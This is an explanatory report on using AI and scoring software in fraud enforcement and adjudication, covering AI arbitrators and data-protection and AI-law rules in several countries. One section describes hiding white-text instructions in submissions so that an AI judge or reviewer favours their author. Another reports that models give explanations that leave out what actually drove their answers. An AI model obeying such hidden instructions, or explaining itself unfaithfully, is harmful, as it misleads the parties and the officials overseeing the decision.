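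The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes software that first summarises each side's claims and evidence, which the parties then correct. The software analyses the main issues, takes comments from a human arbitrator and drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The association stresses that the human always decides, but the parties see neither the software's analysis nor its draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or signed it unchanged. They can at least correct the summaries, whereas asylum applicants in Britain cannot correct theirs.

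The association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. In February it gave a different estimate, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that the time would fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or by 40–50%. As of March the service had not issued any awards, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so the February estimate must have been a forecast.

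LawNext's *Legal tech startup to launch AI powered arbitration service* (2025) describes a more ambitious plan, Arbitrus.ai, whose founders promised cheaper and more predictable decisions than human arbitrators give. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, as it stands, does not allow US courts to enforce an award made without any human involvement. Law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that she also considers enforcement doubtful. But she said the act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include an agreement to let a machine decide. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

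An arbitrator can also hand a decision over to AI without telling anyone. In Quebec, a care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it came long after a 90-day deadline. His award relied on court decisions and legal writing that an AI tool had invented. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court held he had in effect delegated his authority, because the invented sources were central to his reasoning and he had not checked them. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and an award with one unimportant false citation could survive.

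An American court might not have helped the care provider. US courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

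### What software could do better

Human adjudicators can differ widely in how they decide cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had an 88% chance of winning before one immigration judge and a 5% chance before another in the same building. If a single model decided every case, the result would no longer depend on which judge heard it.

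Software also makes errors easier to measure. An agency can run a model on a thousand closed cases, change only the accused person's name or nationality, and count how many decisions change. It cannot test a judge this way, because a judge who has read a case once cannot decide it afresh. To measure accuracy as well as consistency, the agency needs to know the correct decisions, which it can often establish in fraud cases.

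A quick decision can matter a great deal to someone whose income has stopped. Lee, the doctor who lost his Medicare enrolment over his link to a hospice, waited about eight months for CMS to reconsider. A model could have read his file in minutes, but a faster decision would not shorten the time it takes to collect records and find witnesses, which accounts for much of the delay in a fraud case.

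Cheaper decisions would help people whose claims are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. They would also let the state accuse far more people, as Australia did with Robodebt.

### What human judges add

GPT-5 applied the Kansas cap whenever the law in the experiment required it. In 2019, after the judges had taken part but before the model did, the state's highest court struck down the real cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Judges sometimes have to decide that a rule is wrong, and Posner and Saran warn that a machine that always applies the rules as written could endanger the rule of law if departing from them helps the law develop. Human judges can be rigid too. In the Dutch childcare cases, they enforced the all-or-nothing rule for years as strictly as any software, but they eventually abandoned it even though the legislation had not changed.

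The natural compromise of letting software decide routine cases and send the hard ones to a person can still produce harsh results. If a family cannot prove the last €500 of its childcare costs, its case is easy under an all-or-nothing rule. Software that checked for legal difficulties would find none, and would order the family to repay the whole allowance.

An accused person also needs to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. When software applies a fixed rule, the rule is the reason, but a language model can write an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

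Human reasons can have the same defect. The judges in the war crimes experiment were swayed by sympathy and never mentioned it. With software, someone can change the suspected factor, run the case again and see whether the answer changes. The accused would need access to the system to do this, and might have to fight for it, as the subpostmasters' experience with Horizon suggests.

People may refuse to accept a machine's authority. Posner and Saran predict that voters would probably not tolerate a judge whom they cannot influence through appointments. Drivers generally accept fines from speed cameras, but a fraud judgment is more serious because it can end a career. Even a successful AI arbitrator would do little to justify letting software judge a clinic accused of fraud, because both parties to an arbitration agree to the procedure and the clinic has not.

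### One error in many cases

Suppose human judges would get 5% of 10,000 cases wrong and software would get 2% wrong, so the judges would make 500 mistakes and the software 200. Suppose also that everyone who suffers a mistake appeals. If the appeals go to a different human judge, who is also wrong 5% of the time and is not influenced by the first decision, 25 of the 500 human mistakes would remain, or 10 of the software's 200. If the same software hears appeals from its own decisions, nearly all of its 200 mistakes may remain, because it is likely to analyze each case the same way again.

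Many people never appeal, and the software's mistakes may all fall on one group, such as clinics that recently took over another practice. GPT-4.1 made this kind of error in the car accident test, where it scored 50% by deciding every South Dakota case correctly and every Wyoming case wrongly. Posner and Saran suggest that it always favoured the law of the state where both parties lived. An agency can find such a consistent mistake with a simple test and correct all the affected cases at once, but only if it chooses to check. Michigan re-examined its old fraud findings only under pressure from a lawsuit.

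### Cheating a machine

People who know that software will decide their case can tailor their submissions to it. A party could hide an instruction to a language model in white text on a white page, which a human reader would not see. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work. Developers can strip out hidden text, but subtler attempts are harder to detect. Neither of the experiments with AI judges tested such manipulation, because researchers wrote the briefs for both sides and had no reason to trick the model.

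People may also lie more boldly to a machine than to a person. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had 170 students at a German university draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported, up to €90. Nearly every card was a 2, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

Either a person drawing numbered balls or a computer program then decided whether to check the winner's card and whether to punish a false report. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of receiving only €15. On average the lie paid €60, twice as much as the truth. The odds were the same for everyone, but some students knew these rules while others knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

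| Checker and rules | Students who lied | Students who reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, rules known | 48% | 13% |
| Machine, rules known | 49% | 10% |
| Person, rules hidden | 40% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 58% | 47% |

The differences in how many students lied could be due to chance. But when the rules were hidden, liars facing the machine exaggerated by 3.7 on average, and those facing a person by 3.1. This result is barely statistically significant and is based on 39 liars. There is much stronger evidence that hiding the machine's rules encouraged bigger lies to it, since liars who knew the rules exaggerated by only 2.4.

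The result may not apply to taxpayers, who, unlike students playing for a prize, may feel a civic duty to be honest or worry about future audits. If it does apply, keeping software like Germany's risk system secret could embolden some of the people it should deter. But publishing the rules would make them easier to evade.

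## How the law separates decision support from decisions

Software rarely has the legal power to find anyone guilty of fraud. More often it produces a score, an official signs the decision, and the agency calls the software "decision support". That label can determine what rights a person has, because several laws give extra protection only against decisions a machine makes.

Suppose a woman receives €900 a month in housing benefit. When her sister repays her a loan in four instalments, a contractor's software treats the deposits as undeclared income and sends the housing office a fraud score of 91 out of 100. A caseworker looks at her file for two minutes and stops the benefit. Caseworkers at that office stop payments in 97% of cases with such a high score. Some legal systems would treat the score itself as the decision, while others would look at what the caseworker did before stopping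 the benefit.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to decisions about a person that result solely from automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. The rule does not distinguish between AI and simple arithmetic, so it could cover a scheme like Robodebt. But it protects only human beings, so the physiotherapy clinic could not use it if it were a company. A separate EU directive contains a similar rule for police and prosecutors who handle criminal cases.

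The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if the person explicitly consents, if the decisions are necessary for a contract with the person, or if a national or EU law authorises them and protects the person's rights. The first two exceptions seldom help a fraud agency, since people who depend on a benefit can hardly consent freely. The GDPR's preamble expressly includes monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law may authorise, and Germany has such a law for automatic tax assessments. A state can therefore automate fraud decisions if its legislature approves this and includes safeguards.

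### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

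The regional data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The Court of Justice held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court reasoned that the term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score's effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

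The Court also treated the score as a decision so that SCHUFA would have to explain it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no such duty, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks used the scores. It did not investigate this itself, and it gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Other courts will have to establish the facts for each kind of score.

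### A fraud score on a caseworker's screen

The contractor in the housing case is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If caseworkers follow its high scores 97% of the time, a court would probably treat the score as the decision, even though a caseworker stopped the money. A court would be much less likely to do so in the earlier worked example, where careful reviewers confirmed only 48% of flags. The outcome would be hard to predict if reviewers confirmed around 75%.

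A high agreement rate alone does not show how much the score influences caseworkers. If colleagues who could not see the score stopped payments in 95% of the same cases, the score would make little difference, but if they did so in only 30%, it would determine most of the outcomes. The court did not discuss such evidence in its judgment, but it referred to a score that "plays a determining role", which suggests that an agency should be able to use that evidence.

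Whether Article 22 applies also depends on the consequences of the score. A letter asking for bank statements would not normally affect the woman seriously enough, but losing €900 a month would. A long investigation that leaves her benefit in place falls between the two, and the SCHUFA judgment does not settle whether Article 22 covers it.

If the housing office ran the software itself, the main question would be whether the caseworker's review was real, because no separate company would know the method while the office did not. The 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result. A two-minute look at the file would be hard to defend under that standard.

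If Article 22 applies, the office may stop benefits this way only if a law authorises it. The woman does not have to object first, because the Court of Justice of the European Union reads the article as a general prohibition. The authorising law must at least let her give her side, challenge the decision and ask for a person to intervene. It must also require appropriate statistical methods and steps to reduce errors.

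### The right to an explanation

She would also want to know why she scored 91. The Court of Justice dealt with this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk, and the customer asked how the assessment had reached that result.

The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough. The company might show how different data would have changed the result. In the housing case, the contractor could say that the score would have been 35 without the four deposits, and the woman would then know that she needed to produce the loan agreement.

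If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not automatically bar access when trade secrets are involved.

A person suspected of fraud may still learn less than a phone customer, because the GDPR lets national laws restrict access rights where necessary and proportionate for purposes such as taxation, social security or preventing crime. The GDPR also guarantees an explanation of the logic involved only for automated decisions under Article 22, so an agency that successfully describes its software as decision support may not have to give one.

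### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves and bans a few uses outright. One ban covers software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on personality traits or a profile, meaning an automated evaluation of the person's characteristics or behaviour. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

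Police therefore may not predict who will commit benefit fraud from age, debts and postcode alone. But if an auditor has found invoices for patients who were already dead, investigators may use software to help work out which employees were involved. The act's preamble also states that the ban does not cover tools that use suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of financial fraud by companies.

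The word "solely" may make the ban quite narrow. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples from the European Commission's help service, describes software that searches for suspects in a missing child case by analysing the movements of registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood and the types of children they abused before. The Commission does not consider this banned if past criminal behaviour and other verifiable facts support the assessment. But an old conviction concerns a different crime, and the exception reads more naturally as requiring facts about the current one. If an old conviction were enough, a developer could avoid the ban by adding a criminal record check to an otherwise forbidden profile.

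Software that the EU's AI Act permits may still be high-risk, and must then meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that matter in enforcement. In policing, they include evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, and profiling people during an investigation. According to the AI Act Service Desk, software that only looks for suspicious patterns in transactions normally falls outside the list, but it becomes high-risk if it also assesses the personal characteristics of the people involved. Network analysis of payments between companies could therefore become high-risk when an analyst adds information about the owners.

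The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses also covers software that helps courts research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of systems that draft judgments. The act's preamble says a human must make the final decision, but no article expressly forbids automated judgments.

### A reviewer does not change the category

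Housing benefit falls under a different part of Annex III, which covers access to essential public benefits. In an AI Act Service Desk example very close to the woman's case, software flags benefit applications for possible fraud and a human case handler then decides whether each claim is fraudulent. The Commission calls this software high-risk because a flag can lead to closer scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

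The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, because classification depends on what the provider intends the software to do. Whether caseworkers follow the score 97% or 48% of the time matters greatly under the SCHUFA test, but under the AI Act the same software is high-risk at either rate, even before any caseworker has used it.

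A provider can avoid the high-risk category if its software performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. But the text of the act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, rules this out for any listed system that profiles people. Scoring how likely someone is to commit fraud is clearly profiling. A vendor could not avoid this rule by selling one module that finds unusual deposits and another that ranks the recipients, because the European Commission would assess the two together.

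The exemption is more useful for software that organises files, such as a program that indexes financial documents or one that gathers a person's previous convictions and probation reports for an officer. The Commission also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, because the tool only summarises and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports.

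That last example is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a provider cannot exempt a system merely by requiring human involvement. As with the British asylum summaries, an omission could mislead even a caseworker who reviews the original. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

### Taxes, insurance and companies

The AI Act treats tax audits more leniently than benefit checks. According to its preamble, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, software intended specifically for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities does not count as high-risk law enforcement software. Many tax audits are administrative, so a model that selects taxpayers for them is probably not high-risk under the law enforcement category.

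The EU AI Act can draw odd distinctions between similar fraud models. A model that flags a family for wrongly claiming €2,000 in childcare costs is probably high-risk if the state pays the money as a benefit, but probably not if the family deducts it from its tax bill. The Dutch childcare allowance was a benefit that the tax authority administered, so a model like the one used in the childcare allowance scandal would probably be high-risk today, while one for ordinary income tax might not be. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to both kinds of model.

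Some of the rules also do not apply to private insurers. Annex III covers software that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but the AI Act Service Desk says it does not cover checking whether a claim is valid. The text published by Mishcon de Reya also lists credit scoring as high-risk, except for software that detects financial fraud.

Companies get the least protection. Software that assesses only companies' claims for reimbursement is outside the benefits category, so the model that flagged the physiotherapy clinic would probably not be high-risk if the clinic were a company. A self-employed physiotherapist is harder to classify. The draft guidelines count sole traders as natural persons, but their credit-score example treats a system that uses only business data as not evaluating a person. The owner of a small practice could lose just as much from a wrong flag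 whether or not the practice is a company.

### What the oversight duty requires

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

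These two duties would help a caseworker who has never heard of automation bias, but they mainly concern what she is able to do, not how well she does it. Neither expressly requires the agency to measure how many false flags its staff catch. An office could train its caseworkers well, give them full authority to disagree, and still assign them so many files that they confirm 97% of the flags.

The act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate. A second check helps if the first reviewer is careless, but it would have done little to help Robert Williams in Detroit, because both reviewers would have seen the same resemblance.

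### Which rules already apply

The ban on predicting crime solely from profiles has applied since 2 February 2025, but most duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. They were due to start in August 2026 until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027.

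A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. An agency could therefore introduce a fraud model on 1 December 2027 and use it for two years and eight months before it had to comply. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, but this right will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

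The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk may also change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026. Until they become law, the woman would rely on the existing article and the SCHUFA judgment.

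### Britain looks for meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

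The act also relaxed the main rule. Agencies and companies may now generally make automated decisions about people without relying on one of the three exceptions in Article 22, if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, so people claiming disability benefits will often have more protection than people claiming housing benefit.

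Separate rules let British police and prosecutors postpone some of these safeguards if, for example, informing a suspect would obstruct an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

The data protection regulator's earlier guidance on AI says reviewers must not routinely apply a system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and they should weigh it against all available data and other relevant factors. The regulator set out to revise its guidance on automated decisions for the new act. Under that earlier guidance, a two-minute check followed by agreement in 97% of cases looks weak, although the statute sets no minimum time or rate of disagreement.

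The British test is mainly about the person who makes the decision, so a decision based on a misleading output can pass it. An asylum caseworker who reads the whole transcript, considers the arguments and writes the decision is meaningfully involved, even if an incomplete summary led him to overlook a correction the applicant made. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit, but they could adopt its reasoning.

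### American due process weighs the risk of error

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. But the Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits a person is already entitled to as property. The protection applies whether an official or a computer program stops the money, and it also covers companies that have a protected right to a payment.

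Courts usually decide how much process someone is due by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits for anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire saying his condition had not improved, but officials got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and concluded that he could work. They told him why and let him reply in writing, then ended the benefits. He argued that he should have had a hearing first.

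The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge and held that courts must weigh three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Court thought that medical reports were usually reliable enough for a written procedure and that disabled workers who lost their benefits could often turn to other help. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, leaving him and his family to sleep in one bed.

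The justices had the same difficulty measuring errors as anyone who studies fraud flags. One side cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among people who appealed, while the other cited an overall rate of 3.3%, which counts every decision that was not appealed as correct. The Court treated neither figure as decisive in judging fairness.

The second consideration would often favour someone flagged by software. In the worked example of 100,000 cases, carefully reviewing all 5,850 flags before any payment stopped would cost $292,500 at $50 per file, or about $98 for each of the 2,970 innocent people it spared. If a typical payment is $900 a month, the review would be well worth the cost unless the 90 real violations that reviewers wrongly dismissed involved very large sums. Courts can seldom make this calculation because agencies rarely publish the error rates.

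Some cases are easier because the agency gave people no real chance to respond. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed people accused by Michigan's MiDAS to pursue due process claims against agency officials. Cases about temporary measures, such as Medicare payment suspensions, are harder because providers may struggle to show that they have a protected right to the money during an investigation.

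### A risk score at sentencing

*State v. Loomis* (2016) applied due process to a risk score that a judge used directly in sentencing. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS software rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

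Loomis argued that he could not check the score because its developer kept the method secret, and that a score calculated from group data denied him an individual sentence. The state supreme court replied that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. It also thought the sentence was individual enough because the judge had considered other factors. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can safely stay in the community.

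The court required warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority defendants.

The Wisconsin and European courts both asked whether a score determined the outcome, but they looked at different evidence. The Court of Justice considered what banks usually did when they received a low score, whereas the Wisconsin court relied heavily on one judge's account of his own reasoning. Evidence of usual practice is generally better, because people often do not know how much a number influenced them. The European approach to trade secrets would also have helped Loomis more, because a court or regulator could have examined the method on his behalf.

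### Federal rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. AI is high-impact under these rules if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on certain interests, such as civil rights or access to government services. It can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Under the memorandum, a number of uses are presumed to be high-impact, including several in law enforcement.

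Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also monitor the system, train staff, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and were supposed to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

A score that led caseworkers to stop 97% of benefits would very probably be a principal basis for their decisions. An agency whose software only ranks cases for investigation could argue that the principal basis is the evidence found later. That argument would be reasonable if investigators gathered new evidence, but weak if payments stopped right after the software flagged the case. The memorandum instructs agencies but generally gives nobody a right to sue.

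Because these rules cover only AI, they can miss simpler calculations that do just as much harm. The memorandum would probably not apply if a Medicare contractor suspended hospices only because their live discharge rates exceeded a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act has the same limitation because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Probably neither would have covered the averaging in Robodebt.

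### Canada covers software that assists

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019, with later amendments. It covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of the person making an administrative decision. A department therefore could not exempt a fraud score from the directive by calling it decision support.

A department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, which range from brief and reversible effects to irreversible and permanent ones. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the higher two. The department must also publish the assessment, tell people that it uses automation, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them.

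This scale matches safeguards to possible harm better than a single line between human and automated decisions does. Its weakness is that each department assesses its own system. A department might call a benefit freeze reversible because it can pay the withheld money later, although by then the woman could have lost her flat. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so someone harmed by a breach has less to rely on in court.

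### Australia after Robodebt

Under Australian law, a machine's output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive part of the interest on his debt if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date. He borrowed money and paid, but the office later demanded the remaining interest. Two of the three federal judges held that the letter was not a binding decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

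By this reasoning, someone who receives an automated letter may be unable to rely on it or challenge it as a decision. The social security legislation avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as the department head's, so people can appeal. This right of appeal did not prevent Robodebt, because it helps only people who use it.

The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, with clear routes to review and plain explanations of how each process works. It also wanted agencies to let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, and suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these proposals in whole or in principle and began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

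A more limited reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under amended privacy law, agencies and many businesses must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The requirement covers decisions that software makes alone and those to which it contributes substantially and directly. A benefit claimant could learn from the policy that an agency uses fraud scores, but not whether a score caused the agency to stop her payments. The amendment gives her no right to human review.

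### The same flag under each set of rules

Each country in the table has a hypothetical housing office with the same contractor, the same software and caseworkers who follow 97% of high scores. In the American rows, the office is a federal agency unless otherwise noted. The last column covers whether the physiotherapy clinic, run as a company, could benefit from the same rules if it were flagged in a similar way.

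| Rules | How they treat the score | What the woman gets | Protection for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably a decision in itself, because caseworkers nearly always follow it | A ban unless a law authorises the process, plus human review, an explanation and a right to contest | None |
| EU AI Act | High-risk, however often caseworkers disagree | Trained oversight and an explanation, from December 2027 for new systems and by August 2030 for older public ones | Probably none |
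| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Part of an automated decision if the two-minute check is not meaningful | Information, a chance to respond, human review and a right to contest | None |
| US due process | One source of possible error, whoever decides | Notice and a chance to respond, with the details depending on the *Mathews* balance | Yes, if it has a protected right to the money |
| *Loomis*, in Wisconsin courts | Not applicable to the benefit decision | If convicted of a crime, limits on how a judge may use a risk score | None in practice |
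| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact if the software counts as AI and the score is a principal basis for stopping payments | Testing, monitoring, oversight and usually an appeal, but generally no right to sue | Possibly, through the same internal checks |
| Canada's directive | Covered because it assists a decision | Notice, reasons and a way to challenge the decision, with a human decision at the two higher impact levels | Yes, for federal administrative decisions |
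| Australian law | Covered by the new disclosure duty if it contributes substantially and directly | A general description in the privacy policy and the ordinary right to appeal | Ordinary appeals only |

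## Safeguards inside the enforcing agency

Laws on human oversight mostly require that a competent person be able to overrule the software. Whether reviewers do so depends largely on how the agency organises their work, including what they see first and how long they have for each file.

In December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises other federal agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2024-5, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*. ACUS recommends that agencies consider whether a tool will "devolve decisional authority to automated systems" and whether officials can understand and explain its output. ACUS also recommends that agencies train the staff who rely on a tool, list on their websites the tools they use to investigate people, and give the public a way to complain. The recommendation is not binding, and its eight paragraphs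 do not cover what evidence an agency needs before it freezes a payment, how to test reviewers, or whether an appeal should halt a sanction.

New Zealand's 2026 guidance for regulators covers reviewers in more detail. The Ministry for Regulation wants them to reach decisions they can defend independently of what the AI suggested. Its checklist includes questions about whether the agency can pause or reverse the system, whether its records would let someone reconstruct a decision, and whether people can appeal to a human. The ministry says a regulator that cannot answer yes should stop and fix the problem first. But the guidance sets no numerical targets, and the ministry called it "high level and advisory" in a reply to an information request, *OIA Response AI Guidance and Maori and Te Tiriti o Waitangi* (2026).

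### Fourteen minutes a case

An agency can check whether it has enough reviewers before it buys software. In the worked example of 100,000 cases, the software produced 5,850 flags. Ten reviewers working seven hours a day for 20 days would have 1,400 hours, or about 14 minutes per flag, with no allowance for meetings or sick leave.

In fourteen minutes, a reviewer may notice that a wage record belongs to someone else with the same name, but cannot get the physiotherapy clinic's payroll, compare it with the appointment book and telephone patients. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the ten reviewers can finish about 1,870 files, leaving nearly 4,000 flags unreviewed. The agency could hire 22 more reviewers or raise the software's threshold so that it produces fewer flags.

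If the agency does neither, the reviewers will have to hurry. At the earlier rates of five minutes to confirm a flag and thirty to dismiss one, they have time to dismiss at most 37% of the flags, but 85% are false.

The agency also has to decide whether to keep paying the clinic when nobody reviews a flag in time. If payments continue, the shortage of reviewers costs the agency money. If payments stop, the shortage costs the clinic money instead, and the agency has little reason to hire more reviewers.

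### Independent evidence before a sanction

A corroboration rule forbids any adverse step, such as a payment freeze or a charge, until an official has evidence from a source independent of the software. Suppose investigators find such evidence for 80% of the true flags and misleading evidence for 5% of the false ones. About 720 true flags and 250 false ones would pass, raising precision from 15% to 74%.

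This works only if the evidence really is independent. If an investigator supports a billing flag with a chart of the same bills, nearly every false flag will pass too, and precision will stay near 15%. Detroit police made a similar mistake when they followed a face match with a photo lineup. An agency can make the rule harder to evade by naming the sources that count, such as patients or payroll records, and excluding anything calculated from the data behind the flag.

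The rule would delay action against the other 180 violators in the example, and a sham supplier among them could disappear with the money. An emergency exception would help if each freeze expired after, say, ten days unless someone had found independent evidence. Without a time limit, officials could treat almost any case as an emergency.

Most of the evidence for corroboration comes from agencies that didn't use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme largely stopped asking employers for pay records. It is strong evidence of what can happen without corroboration, but it doesn't show how well a written rule requiring it would work in an office that has 14 minutes for each case.

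Agencies can also give the decision to a team that had no part in choosing or investigating the case. Each file must then be read twice, but the second team has no need to defend the model or justify months of work. The review helps only if the second team forms its own view, so it should receive the documents without the first team's conclusions. Separation will also achieve little if both teams report to a manager whose target is the amount of money recovered.

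### A British queue without risk scores

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to refer requests for Universal Credit advances to employees for review. According to the department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the reviewers do not see a risk rating or learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes randomly sampled control cases in with the referrals.

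Hiding the score prevents anchoring but also withholds useful information from the reviewer. If the model flagged an applicant for sharing a bank account with a known fraudster, the reviewer may miss the connection. An agency could have her record a provisional decision, then show her the flag and the reasons for it before she makes a final decision, and keep both decisions on file.

Staff may still guess why a case has reached them. If nine in ten referrals come from the model, a sensible employee will treat every referral as suspicious. The DWP's record does not give the share of referrals that are controls, and it reports no test of whether employees decide differently when they can see the score.

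The controls let the department compare the model with random selection, and in 2024–25 the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. The record does not give the refusal rates behind that ratio. Employees could have refused 2% of the controls and 6% of the flagged requests, clearing nearly everyone the model referred, or 25% and 75%, turning away a quarter of randomly chosen applicants. The department estimates that fraud and error made up at most £60 million (7.5%) of the £800 million it advanced that year. That estimate measures money rather than people and covers only advances that passed the checks, but a 25% refusal rate among the controls would still be hard to explain.

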